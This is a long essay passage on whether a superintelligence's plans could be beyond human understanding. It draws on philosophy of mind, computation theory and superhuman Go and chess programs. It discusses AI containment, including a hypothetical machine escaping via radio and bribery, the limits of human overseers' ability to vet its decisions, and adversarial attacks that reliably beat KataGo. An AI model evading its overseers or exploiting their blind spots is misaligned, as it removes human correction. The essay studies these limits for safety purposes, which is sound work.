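| Chess in a room with a human opponent | No | Very little, since a player could bribe the opponent or switch the pieces |
| Chemistry | No | Some things very firmly, such as turning lead into gold |
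| Persuading people | No | Very little that anyone can state |

Noughts and crosses is again the limiting case. Every agent is containable in the abstract game, so no agent is uncontainable in all domains. A game played in the real world allows more. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that, to avoid another draw, makes its transistors act as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Part of this absurd-sounding plan has a precedent, since Bird and Layzell's circuits became radio receivers without anyone intending it. The entry on rich domains accordingly ranks real-world noughts and crosses as richer than abstract Go.

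This leads to the claim that almost all real-world domains are rich, or may be for all we know, because most things in the world affect many others. But an influence widens an agent's options only if the agent can control it. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but nobody could use pebbles to steer it. The evolved circuits show that people are not always good at guessing which influences an agent can control. Richness also depends partly on design. Bird and Layzell observe that conventional engineers insulate the parts of a system from each other to minimise unforeseen side effects. Constraining the evolutionary search in this way would make its circuits easier to understand, but it would rule out some unusual designs.

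In its most precise form, the claim is that we should assume at least a one-in-three chance that any superintelligence whose options go beyond those of one very restricted machine is cognitively uncontainable. That machine tries to prove theorems that people have chosen beforehand, using the standard axioms of set theory. A separate checker reports only whether the proof is valid, and the operators then destroy the checker.

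The one-in-three figure is not based on a calculation. It replaces the vague "almost all" with a definite number, but it is also a much weaker claim. If almost all domains are rich, the probability should be close to one, whereas the one-in-three claim could be true even if most superintelligences were containable. The figure also covers only ordinary uncontainability, which a chess program already has over a novice. It makes sense as a rule for cautious designers, since nobody should rely on a prison that has a one-in-three chance of an exit they haven't thought of. It has little value as an estimate of how often people would fail to recognise a superintelligence's plans.

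### Reasons to expect it, and reasons not to

The historical argument for strong uncontainability is that earlier generations lacked facts that later plans depended on, and it would be odd if ours were the first to have them all. But later generations were no cleverer. They had the results of centuries of experiments by a great many people, and a superintelligence would also have to get its extra facts from somewhere. People also understand everyday physics far better now than in the tenth century, so it may hold fewer surprises like the air conditioner. The argument is stronger in fields where our knowledge is still patchy.

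Human psychology is complicated, much of it is unknown, and the weaknesses already found in it have often surprised people. A superintelligence could therefore very likely think of ways to influence people that we haven't. Our ignorance of psychology is weaker evidence that we couldn't recognise in advance that those ways would work, because most of the manipulation we know about, such as flattery and false urgency, looks effective as soon as someone describes it. One exception is a 1997 episode of a Japanese cartoon, whose rapidly flashing red and blue light sent hundreds of children to hospital, some of them with seizures. Someone who had never heard of photosensitive epilepsy would not have expected a few seconds of coloured light to do that, and nobody knows how many more such facts there are.

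Some people cite the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in so large and old a universe, as evidence against surprises like faster-than-light travel. If unknown physics allowed such travel, civilisations from much further away could have reached us, and their absence would be harder to explain. This evidence is weak. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that such travel is possible, and a 50% chance that, if it were, somebody would have used it to reach us. Suppose also that nobody could have reached us without it. Seeing no aliens then lowers your 1% to about 0.5%. It also gives no evidence about what a clever agent could do with a laboratory or a conversation.

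Chemistry supports a firmer limit. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but don't change the number of protons, so even the cleverest agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The limit applies only to that method. Physicists have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold in a particle accelerator, so it would have been wrong to say that no method could ever work.

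A plan can also be hard to recognise even when there are firm limits on what can happen. Chemists know the chemistry of lithium very well, but nobody can predict from it that lithium will steady a patient's mood. Likewise, any molecular machines a superintelligence built would have to obey known chemistry, but a chemist who saw the drawings might still be baffled.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes the bolder argument that a superintelligence would very likely not overturn the known laws of physics, so inventions that make the best use of those laws may look familiar to us even if they are better than ours. Krenn and colleagues' detectors are a counterexample in that they did not look familiar at first. The program worked entirely within known optics, on an instrument that thousands of people had studied for decades, yet one of the leading experts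 on that instrument thought the result looked ridiculous. It became familiar after months of work, during which the design stayed the same.

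## Whether anything lies beyond human understanding in principle

Physicists took months to make sense of one strange detector, and someone from the tenth century would have needed years of schooling to make sense of an air conditioner. Both could have got there in the end. A chimpanzee could not, however long anyone spent teaching it, and people who expect a superintelligence to be inscrutable often have this comparison in mind. As an argument, it goes like this:

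1. No teaching would get a chimpanzee to understand an air conditioner.
2. The cause is a difference between chimpanzee minds and human minds.
3. A superintelligence would stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees.
4. So no teaching would get us to understand some of what a superintelligence does.

The first premise is hard to dispute. In the 1970s, a team led by Herbert Terrace raised a young chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned about 125 signs in almost four years, but Terrace concluded that Nim wasn't combining them into sentences. Explaining how an air conditioner works takes sentences such as "the fluid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls", so Nim could not have begun to learn how one works.

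The second premise survives even if most of the gap between what chimpanzees and humans have achieved comes from thousands of years of accumulated language and technology, rather than from individual brains. Vinding (2020) takes this view in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, pointing out that early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science as we do, but had no physics because no culture around them could teach it. The premise is about what teaching can do, and Nim grew up surrounded by modern American culture without absorbing much of it. Vinding also counts the ability to learn language among the ways in which individual humans differ from chimpanzees.

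The third premise is much weaker, partly because it can mean several things. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that Yudkowsky has used the analogy against the AI researcher François Chollet. It calls the analogy "pretty compelling" but then raises doubts about it. The analogy is appealing because humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees. This is a comparison of power, and one group can be far more powerful than another that could be taught to understand everything it does. The sixteenth-century gunner, for example, could have learned how the atomic bomb worked and would still have lost the war.

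Vinding's main objection to the premise, as a comparison of understanding, is that humans have already developed extensive symbolic language and science, which chimpanzees lack, and that this step can happen only once. A better mind could predict the planets' motions a little more accurately than we do, but that improvement is small compared with going from no physics to physics. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas we can reason about many kinds of mind, including some more capable than ours.

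The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, applies this to a "Matrioshka Brain", a hypothetical computer built around a whole star. Naam says he could calculate how much computing it would do in the star's lifetime and how long its messages would take to reach another one. If one surrounded the Sun and another the nearest star, a question and its answer would take more than eight years, and we can know that without knowing what the question was. Hanson and Naam make a good case that we would understand a superintelligence far better than a chimpanzee understands us. But the opposing argument's conclusion is only that *some* of its actions would be beyond our understanding. General knowledge about minds and physics doesn't rule that out, and the fact that we have taken one great step doesn't show that there are no others.

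Vinding also questions how far above us a machine could be. On the Elo scale, which predicts chess results from the difference between two players' ratings, an early beginner has about 300 points and the highest human rating ever is 2882. Vinding cites estimates that put perfect play at around 3600, which would place the best human about 700 points below perfection and almost 2,600 above the beginner. Vinding grants that chess is only one game. The scale also measures who wins, which is a poor guide to who can follow an explanation. With commentary, the beginner can understand much of a champion's game, even though the gap between them is more than three times the gap between the champion and perfect play.

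### Minds with built-in limits

Some philosophers argue directly from the nature of human minds. Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* introduced the idea of cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys may grasp things that rats can't, but they are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons are still real, so closure is a limit of the mind and doesn't imply anything strange about what the mind can't grasp.

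McGinn also describes what closure might be like from the inside. A mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived could watch iron rust and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so it would stay puzzled forever. McGinn thinks humans are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection makes us aware of our conscious states but not of what connects them to the brain, and practising it wouldn't help. He admits that our long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and he also cites how deeply it baffles us as evidence.

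Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that being baffled by something doesn't show that we can't find the true theory of it. "Understanding" can mean having a true theory or finding a theory intuitive. People once found it intuitive, wrongly, that the Sun circles the Earth. Physicists find quantum mechanics bizarre but use it to make extremely accurate predictions. We might likewise discover the true theory of consciousness and never find it intuitive.

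*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) uses the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, to illustrate the difference between being unable to picture something and being unable to form a true theory of it. Probably no one can picture a tesseract, but its edges are easy to count. You make a tesseract by moving a cube in a fourth direction. The cube has 12 edges where it starts and 12 where it stops, and each of its 8 corners traces out another edge on the way, which makes 32. If a superintelligence's plans were opaque only in the way a tesseract is, overseers could still work out what the plans would do. Being unable to form a true theory at all would be more worrying, but bafflement is weak evidence for that.

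According to Boudry and colleagues, Fodor (1983) argues more generally in *Modularity of Mind* that every finite cognitive system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". But by the same argument, a superintelligence would have limits too, and they may be the same as ours. A restriction on how a mind represents things also need not restrict what it can represent. Similarly, English uses only 26 letters, but people have written books in it about almost everything.

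People can also acquire concepts by relying on experts and instruments. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still own an elm, worry about its health and ask a tree surgeon to look at it. This gets around many of the limits of a single brain, but it only works if someone else has the concept. If only a superintelligence had the concept, people could learn the word and repeat what the machine told them, but they would be no better at judging whether that was true.

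McGinn has since broadened his claim. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he calls closure "a biological law" but says the explanations suggested for it are not very impressive. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, discusses a milder possibility, the "alien scientist hypothesis". Scientists with very different minds might describe the world in ways we couldn't make sense of, even though we could describe the same facts in our own way. In that case, a superintelligence's private notes could be unreadable to us, but a translation could still be possible.

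### What we cannot even imagine

In McGinn's example, people at least know what they want explained. The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, wonders whether our understanding has limits we couldn't notice. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't understand our questions about reality or even conceive of what a question is. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality might require other mental tools, as basic as asking questions, that we are equally unable to imagine.

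Wolpert has several reasons for suspecting that some things lie beyond human understanding. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors only the abilities they needed to survive on the African savanna. Yet we can do particle physics, which wouldn't have helped them survive. Wolpert thinks a feedback loop between culture and technology may explain this, but he suspects that the loop has only extended the abilities we started with, without adding new kinds.

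Wolpert also argues statistically that, because every other species lacks some of the abilities it would need to understand reality fully, we very probably do too. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if all *n* cases so far have been alike, the next one will be like them with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a billion species, that probability is almost 1. Wolpert calls this argument crude, and it is. No other species can write, so the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans can't either.

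Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of our mathematics, in which every statement and proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human language has the same form. Wolpert finds it suspicious that the deepest truths about the universe should fit a form we developed for talking to each other. An ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might also think that its trails could describe everything.

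Wolpert may be right about that, but a digital computer also works with finite strings of symbols. If parts of reality don't fit into such strings, a superintelligence running on digital hardware would miss them too. Its thoughts could in principle be printed out, though the printout might be far too long for anyone to read. Wolpert's limit would separate us from the machine only if the machine could compute things that no ordinary computer can. He discusses proposals for such machines, but nobody has built one. He also suggests putting his question to our successors, including AIs, which he expects within 50 to 100 years. If they said there were things we couldn't conceive of, we would have to take the details on trust.

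In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy calls an AI's decision incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. He argues that such decisions must exist, partly because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and so can't fully understand a mind with many more. This is a very demanding standard for understanding. Engineers understand one-terabyte disks well enough to design them, even though each disk has 2 to the power of eight trillion possible states.

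Yampolskiy also proposes that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond human understanding, because nobody has scored that high. But IQ tests only rank people against each other. On the usual scale, fewer than one person in a hundred billion trillion would score 250, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. The number therefore doesn't correspond to any known level of ability, and nobody has identified a concept that requires it. Yampolskiy then restates the third premise of the chimpanzee argument with a different comparison, saying that explaining quantum physics to a four-year-old raised by wolves would probably be easier than a superintelligence explaining some of its decisions to the smartest human.

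### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation by guessing at explanations and criticising them. He accepts that other minds could be faster or have better memories. But people can get more speed and memory from computers, so he thinks neither advantage would make an idea permanently impossible for people to understand. In his view, claiming that some further barrier exists means claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which is no better than calling it supernatural.

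McGinn's example of electrons responds to that last step. Monkeys can't understand electrons, and nobody thinks this makes electrons supernatural. Deutsch would reply that people, unlike monkeys, are universal explainers, but that is the point in dispute. The success of science so far supports him but doesn't prove that science will succeed everywhere.

The theory of computation seems to offer something closer to a proof. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can do the same. So if a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could work through every step of its thinking.

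But working through the steps is different from understanding them. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle illustrated this by imagining a man who speaks no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle was arguing that computers don't understand anything, which many people reject, but few would say that the man learns Chinese. Computational universality is also surprisingly easy to achieve. Players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can set up a game whose moves carry out any given computation, and nobody thinks the cards understand anything.

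The proof also assumes unlimited time. A person doing one step a second, sixteen hours a day for eighty years, would complete about 1.7 billion steps. A laptop can do that in about a second. Paper would help with memory, but the person would still have to grasp how the steps fit together, and Wolpert notes that we can hold only about seven items in mind at once. If an idea required holding seven hundred, humans might be able to understand it in principle even though no actual person ever could.

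Boudry and colleagues argue that people don't have to rely on their brains alone to understand something. Writing stores more than we can remember, and computers run climate models that no scientist could work out in their head. Through teaching, pupils can learn in a few years what took the best mathematicians centuries to discover. People can also divide the work. Probably no single scientist understands everything that went into the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but the scientific community does. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes Naam's example of the chip-maker Intel, where large teams of people and computers design chips for better computers, which are then used to design the next chips. Naam considers such organisations greater-than-human intelligences that already exist.

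How far people can extend their understanding by dividing up a problem depends on whether it splits into parts that one person can understand. The fictional machine adjusts a patient's medicine according to thousands of bodily variables. There are about 166 million ways to choose three variables from just 1,000. If reviewers took a minute to check how each set of three interacts, a thousand people working full-time could finish in under a year and a half. Each would then understand a small part of the machine's reasoning. If the parts added up to a few general principles, somebody could write these down and teach them. Otherwise, the reviewers could vouch for their own parts, but nobody could usefully explain why the patient's dose went up on a particular day.

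Boudry and colleagues think that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it. That is a fair demand, and neither McGinn nor Wolpert meets it. But the lack of a proven barrier doesn't prove there is none, so Deutsch's claim is also unproven. Boudry and colleagues think that if there is a limit, progress would probably slow gradually, with each advance taking more effort than the last.

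### Moves that are best for no short reason

David Manheim proposed that superintelligence might stay bounded and mostly understandable, or might scale beyond anything we could follow. Manheim observed that superhuman chess programs still play chess, and that people can follow much of what they do. The writer Gwern Branwen replied by citing endgame tablebases, which give the perfect move in every position with few pieces. Some of the wins in them take dozens of moves. Gwern argued that the only explanation for why these moves are best is that a computer checked all the alternatives, and that people who feel they understand them are mostly fooling themselves. In Gwern's view, a more intelligent mind would do no better, because there is no neat reason to find, just as there is none for the value of the billionth digit of pi.

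A related mathematical idea is incompressibility. Suppose you want to tell a friend the results of a million coin tosses. If heads and tails alternated, you could say so in a few words. But if the coin was fair, the results will almost certainly have no pattern that lets you shorten the list, and you would have to send more or less all of it.

You can see why by counting. Three tosses have eight possible results, from HHH to TTT. There are only seven shorter strings of H and T, including the empty string, so at least one result has no shorter code. Codes at most half as long become scarcer as the strings get longer. Twenty tosses have 1,048,576 possible results, but there are only 2,047 strings of ten letters or fewer, including the empty string, so at most 0.2% of the results can have such a code.

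Yampolskiy uses this kind of counting to argue that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and shorter than a full description of the system. He imagines a program that approves mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. If it reports the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 that also contributed. But counting shows only that most possible strings are incompressible, and an AI's decisions are not a random sample of possible strings. People's ability to repay loans follows patterns. If the other 98 facts rarely change the outcome, the short explanation will nearly always be good enough.

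Gwern's examples aren't strictly incompressible either. A short program can calculate pi to a billion digits, and another can build a tablebase from the rules of chess. But there seems to be no way to reach the answer without a long calculation. A move can be opaque for very different reasons, and not all of them give the superintelligence an advantage.

| Why the move is best | Who doesn't understand it | What would help |
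|---|---|---|
| There is a short reason that people haven't found | Humans, for now | Research or a good teacher |
| There is a reason, but it is too large for one human mind | Humans, though perhaps not a superintelligence | More time, tools and people, if anything |
| Every alternative turns out worse when someone calculates it | Everyone | Repeating the calculation |

A burglar who opens a safe by trying every combination may find that 7294 works. There is no deeper reason why it is 7294 rather than 7295, and a cleverer burglar wouldn't understand the number any better. The chimpanzee analogy fails in such cases, because no mind understands the answer in the way that we understand the air conditioner and the chimpanzee doesn't. People with a computer may also be able to check the answer.

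Wolpert blurs this distinction when he discusses AIs that trade through "smart contracts", which are agreements that computer programs carry out automatically. Because these contracts can encode any program, he concludes that humans cannot, even in theory, predict the results of the AIs' dealings. But the mathematical result behind this conclusion applies to every ordinary computer, so the AIs would have no general method for predicting them either.

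Manheim replied to Gwern that exhaustive search differs from intelligence and works only when there are few enough possibilities to check. Nobody could check every possible virus or molecular machine. To find a good one, a superintelligence would need general ideas about where to look, and explanations are made of general ideas. This is a good reason to expect fewer brute facts in its engineering than in chess endgames, but the ideas might still be too complex for humans to understand.

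It can also be hard to tell which row of the table a case belongs in. Mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every string, so a long search for a pattern may fail even though there is one. Manheim imagined a superintelligence writing music that sounds to us like static, and wondered whether people could tell genius from gibberish. Gwern suggested checking whether other programs could predict or compress the music. If they could, it would have some structure, even if no listener could detect it. If they couldn't, it might still have structure, because a well-encrypted message also looks like static without the key.

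### When a difference of degree is enough

Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would have ideas that no human could grasp, even with unlimited time and help. Many people who worry about AI reply that if humans can't understand a plan before the agent carries it out, it makes little practical difference whether they lack the ability or just the time.

If a team of fifty people needed a year to understand one of a superintelligence's decisions, and the superintelligence made ten a day, its overseers would need 182,500 people to keep up, and every explanation would still arrive a year late. In practice, they would leave nearly all of the decisions unexplained, even though they could understand any one of them.

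This is a strong reply, but making it means giving up the claim that the decisions are inscrutable. They are unexplained, or at best verified but not understood, and how opaque they are depends on how many people work on them and for how long. By contrast, adding a thousand chimpanzees would not help the chimpanzees understand the air conditioner. If the agent had to wait, the fifty people could still understand one decision a year, and they could choose the most important one. They could finish sooner if the agent was willing and able to teach them.

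## What superhuman chess and Go have shown

People have lived with programs they can't beat for longer in board games than anywhere else. In March 2016, nearly two decades after Deep Blue's victory in chess, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Players and researchers have since had years to work out which of the programs' strange moves they can explain, which they can check but not explain, and which were bad.

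In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely.

### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Go teachers had long advised against this because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the edge. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called the move very strange and couldn't say whether it was good or bad. His co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and eventually lost the game.

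AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, so its developers could look up the probability it gave to a human playing there, which was about one in 10,000. That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. AlphaGo later improved by playing against itself, and it chose each move by searching ahead for the one most likely to win.

Players soon worked out that the stone gave AlphaGo strength in the centre, where it supported stones AlphaGo had already played elsewhere, and that this was worth more than the territory it conceded at the edge. So the most famous example of an alien move was surprising and briefly unexplained, but a good club player can now follow the reason for it.

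A sceptic could reply that AlphaGo's moves came without explanations, and that people are good at inventing reasons for a move once they know it won. A better test of understanding is whether players can now find good moves themselves in positions they haven't seen.

### Learning from the programs

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, ran that test on more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, a freely available superhuman program, to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own best choice. The quality of human play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared.

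The players also became more adventurous. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence of moves not found in their records. Before superhuman programs appeared, these new moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards they scored about 0.1 points lower, even though the other moves had improved too.

Players might simply have memorised the programs' favourite openings, but three results count against that as the full explanation:

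- About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved as well.
- By move 21, 99% of games had left all earlier games behind, and play still improved between moves 21 and 50.
- Players also improved at answering an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

The study has no comparison group, because every professional lived through the same change. It also uses KataGo to evaluate play, and many players train with KataGo, so they may have learned to favor the moves it rates highly. But KataGo easily beats professionals in normal play, so those moves are usually good, and a sudden rise after 66 flat years is hard to explain by chance.

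That study measured what players absorbed by themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025, tried to teach them specific ideas. They worked with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. One of the later layers of its neural network turns each position into 16,384 numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers, so that the weighted sum shows how strongly the idea is present in a position. They searched for new ideas in four steps:

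1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one of them 75 Elo points stronger, preferred different moves. The right move in such a position probably depends on something the program learned late.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then computed the weights *v* with the smallest total size for which *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's numbers for the chosen and rejected lines. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.
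3. They used examples of each idea to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and checked whether it improved on fresh examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the ideas.
4. They kept an idea only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its weights better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate ideas passed the researchers' selection. Many of the rest were already familiar or applied to only one position, so their rejection doesn't show that they were beyond human understanding. But the study can't show that people could learn every idea AlphaZero uses, because the researchers kept only ideas that another program could learn.

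The pupils were four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each set | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
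|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it. All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. No control group took both tests without the teaching, so easier puzzles or practice could account for some of the gain. On the other hand, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another, and these answers counted as wrong even though they had seen the idea.

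One puzzle shows what they were learning. A grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero put the bishop on a more aggressive square, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to the natural square. This reached the grandmaster's position with the same player to move, except that Black's pawn had advanced. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which in one variation allowed White to sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Players have long provoked pawn advances like this, but not to prepare that sacrifice. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained why it worked.

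The teaching failed with another idea, in which AlphaZero accepted being a pawn down in return for space and left its own king less sheltered than usual. A grandmaster found the right move in one puzzle before the teaching, but chose the wrong one in a related puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that rules of thumb AlphaZero never learned, such as getting the king to safety early, hold human players back. On this account, AlphaZero mostly uses concepts that grandmasters already have but gives them different weights. This difference is much less alien than a concept nobody could form, and it helps explain how grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few examples without any explanation.

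### Endgames solved backwards

Endgame tablebases, the tables of perfect moves that Gwern Branwen cited, are a harder case. A computer builds one for a particular set of pieces by working backwards:

1. List every position those pieces can form, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark the positions in which White has already given checkmate.
3. Mark every position from which White can move to a marked one.
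4. Mark every position from which all of Black's legal moves lead to a marked one.
5. Repeat the last two steps until there is nothing new to mark, then do the same for Black's wins. Everything left over is a draw.

A king and queen against a king can form fewer than 40,000 essentially different positions, while seven pieces can form about 424 trillion. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo took five months in 2018 to generate a full set of seven-piece tables on two machines, one with more than a terabyte of memory.

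Some of the wins in these tables are extraordinarily long. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, reports a six-piece position that takes 243 perfect moves to win. With seven pieces, the record is a forced checkmate in 549 moves. Many people expected eight pieces to produce a win of more than 1,000 moves, but the longest that Marc Bourzutschky had found among endings without pawns took 584, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. (The 243 and 584 count only the moves up to a decisive capture, so a checkmate would take longer.)

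The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of Stiller's wins and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than someone who had learned the game the day before. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* gives readers the first eight moves of one such win and has them guess the ninth. Every move but one lets Black draw. The article suggests that a reader might understand the ending after "a few decades of intense work".

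People have done better with simpler endings. A queen nearly always beats a rook, but the tablebase defends the rook in ways that no textbook had described. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes masters in a tournament press room failing to beat this defence. Peter Leko, then 14, also failed at first. He lay awake working on it in his head, announced at breakfast that he had found the method, and then won with flawless play.

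Other endings have taken longer. From 1851, players believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a certain fortress. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 moves. The tablebase researcher Guy Haworth says that John Nunn, a grandmaster who wrote three books based on these tables, did as much as anyone to turn the raw data into higher-level information. Nobody has published a method that would let a person play the 243-move win.

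The longest wins are clear examples of play that has been verified but not understood. A separate program can check a table by confirming that each position's entry agrees with the entries for positions one move away. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) notes that this check is straightforward but doesn't provide an intuitive argument for why a winning strategy works.

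It is doubtful, though, that these moves count as the product of intelligence. The program that builds a tablebase is given the rules of chess and nothing else about how to play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases with chess engines, the programs that play whole games. An engine plays strong moves in any position, without a guarantee that they are best, whereas a tablebase only looks up the answer.

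Engines can do as badly as people in these endings. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a position that Black can win by force. Without the eight-piece table, a strong engine rated Black only slightly better and would have shuffled its pieces for the next hundred moves. An engine that easily beats every human missed the win, which fits Gwern's view that a cleverer mind would understand such moves no better than we do.

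A superintelligence could still use exhaustive search as a tool, and its overseers would then see moves that nobody could explain. But exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. Going from seven pieces to eight multiplies the number of positions by about 90, and a chess game starts with 32 pieces. Lichess now hosts tables for only a small fraction of eight-piece positions, although those tables cover about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games.

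### When the strange move is a blunder

Two games after AlphaGo's move 37, Lee played a surprising move of his own, move 78 of the fourth game. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had also put the chance of a human playing this move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo answered badly but still estimated that it had about a 70% chance of winning. Its estimate fell sharply eight moves later. It then played several moves that looked pointless to the commentators and were in fact pointless, and Lee won the game.

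AlphaGo made a baffling move in the second game that was brilliant, and baffling moves in the fourth game of the same match that were mistakes. A spectator who had learned to trust its strange moves after the first of these games would have been wrong to trust the later ones.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a reliable way to produce such mistakes. The researchers trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker had access to what KataGo would do in any position but not to its network's weights, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

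The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that a human beginner can learn to see. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this only one move before it loses the ring.

Humans can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the paper, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have used the same attack against several other superhuman programs.

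KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, late 2023 version | A trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
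| More of the same training, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | The attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | A ring with small groups inside it | 65,536 | 78% |

Searching further helped in some cases. The attacker in the fourth row, which won 81% of its games, won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. All three defences also increased the computation needed to find new attacks. But none of them made the program safe, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to be taught each one separately. Since a different type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues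 suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

These results complicate the Bayesian case for giving a strong player's odd moves the benefit of the doubt. KataGo earned its record against opponents who were trying to play good Go. That record is weak evidence of how well it plays in positions that someone has designed to confuse it, where an amateur who thinks KataGo has blundered is probably right.

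### How far games resemble the world

Go players already had all the facts relevant to move 37, whereas people in the tenth century lacked the knowledge to understand an air conditioner. People caught up with the programs by learning to make better use of facts they already had. A superintelligence working in biology might also know facts that its overseers don't, and games provide no evidence about how quickly people could learn those.

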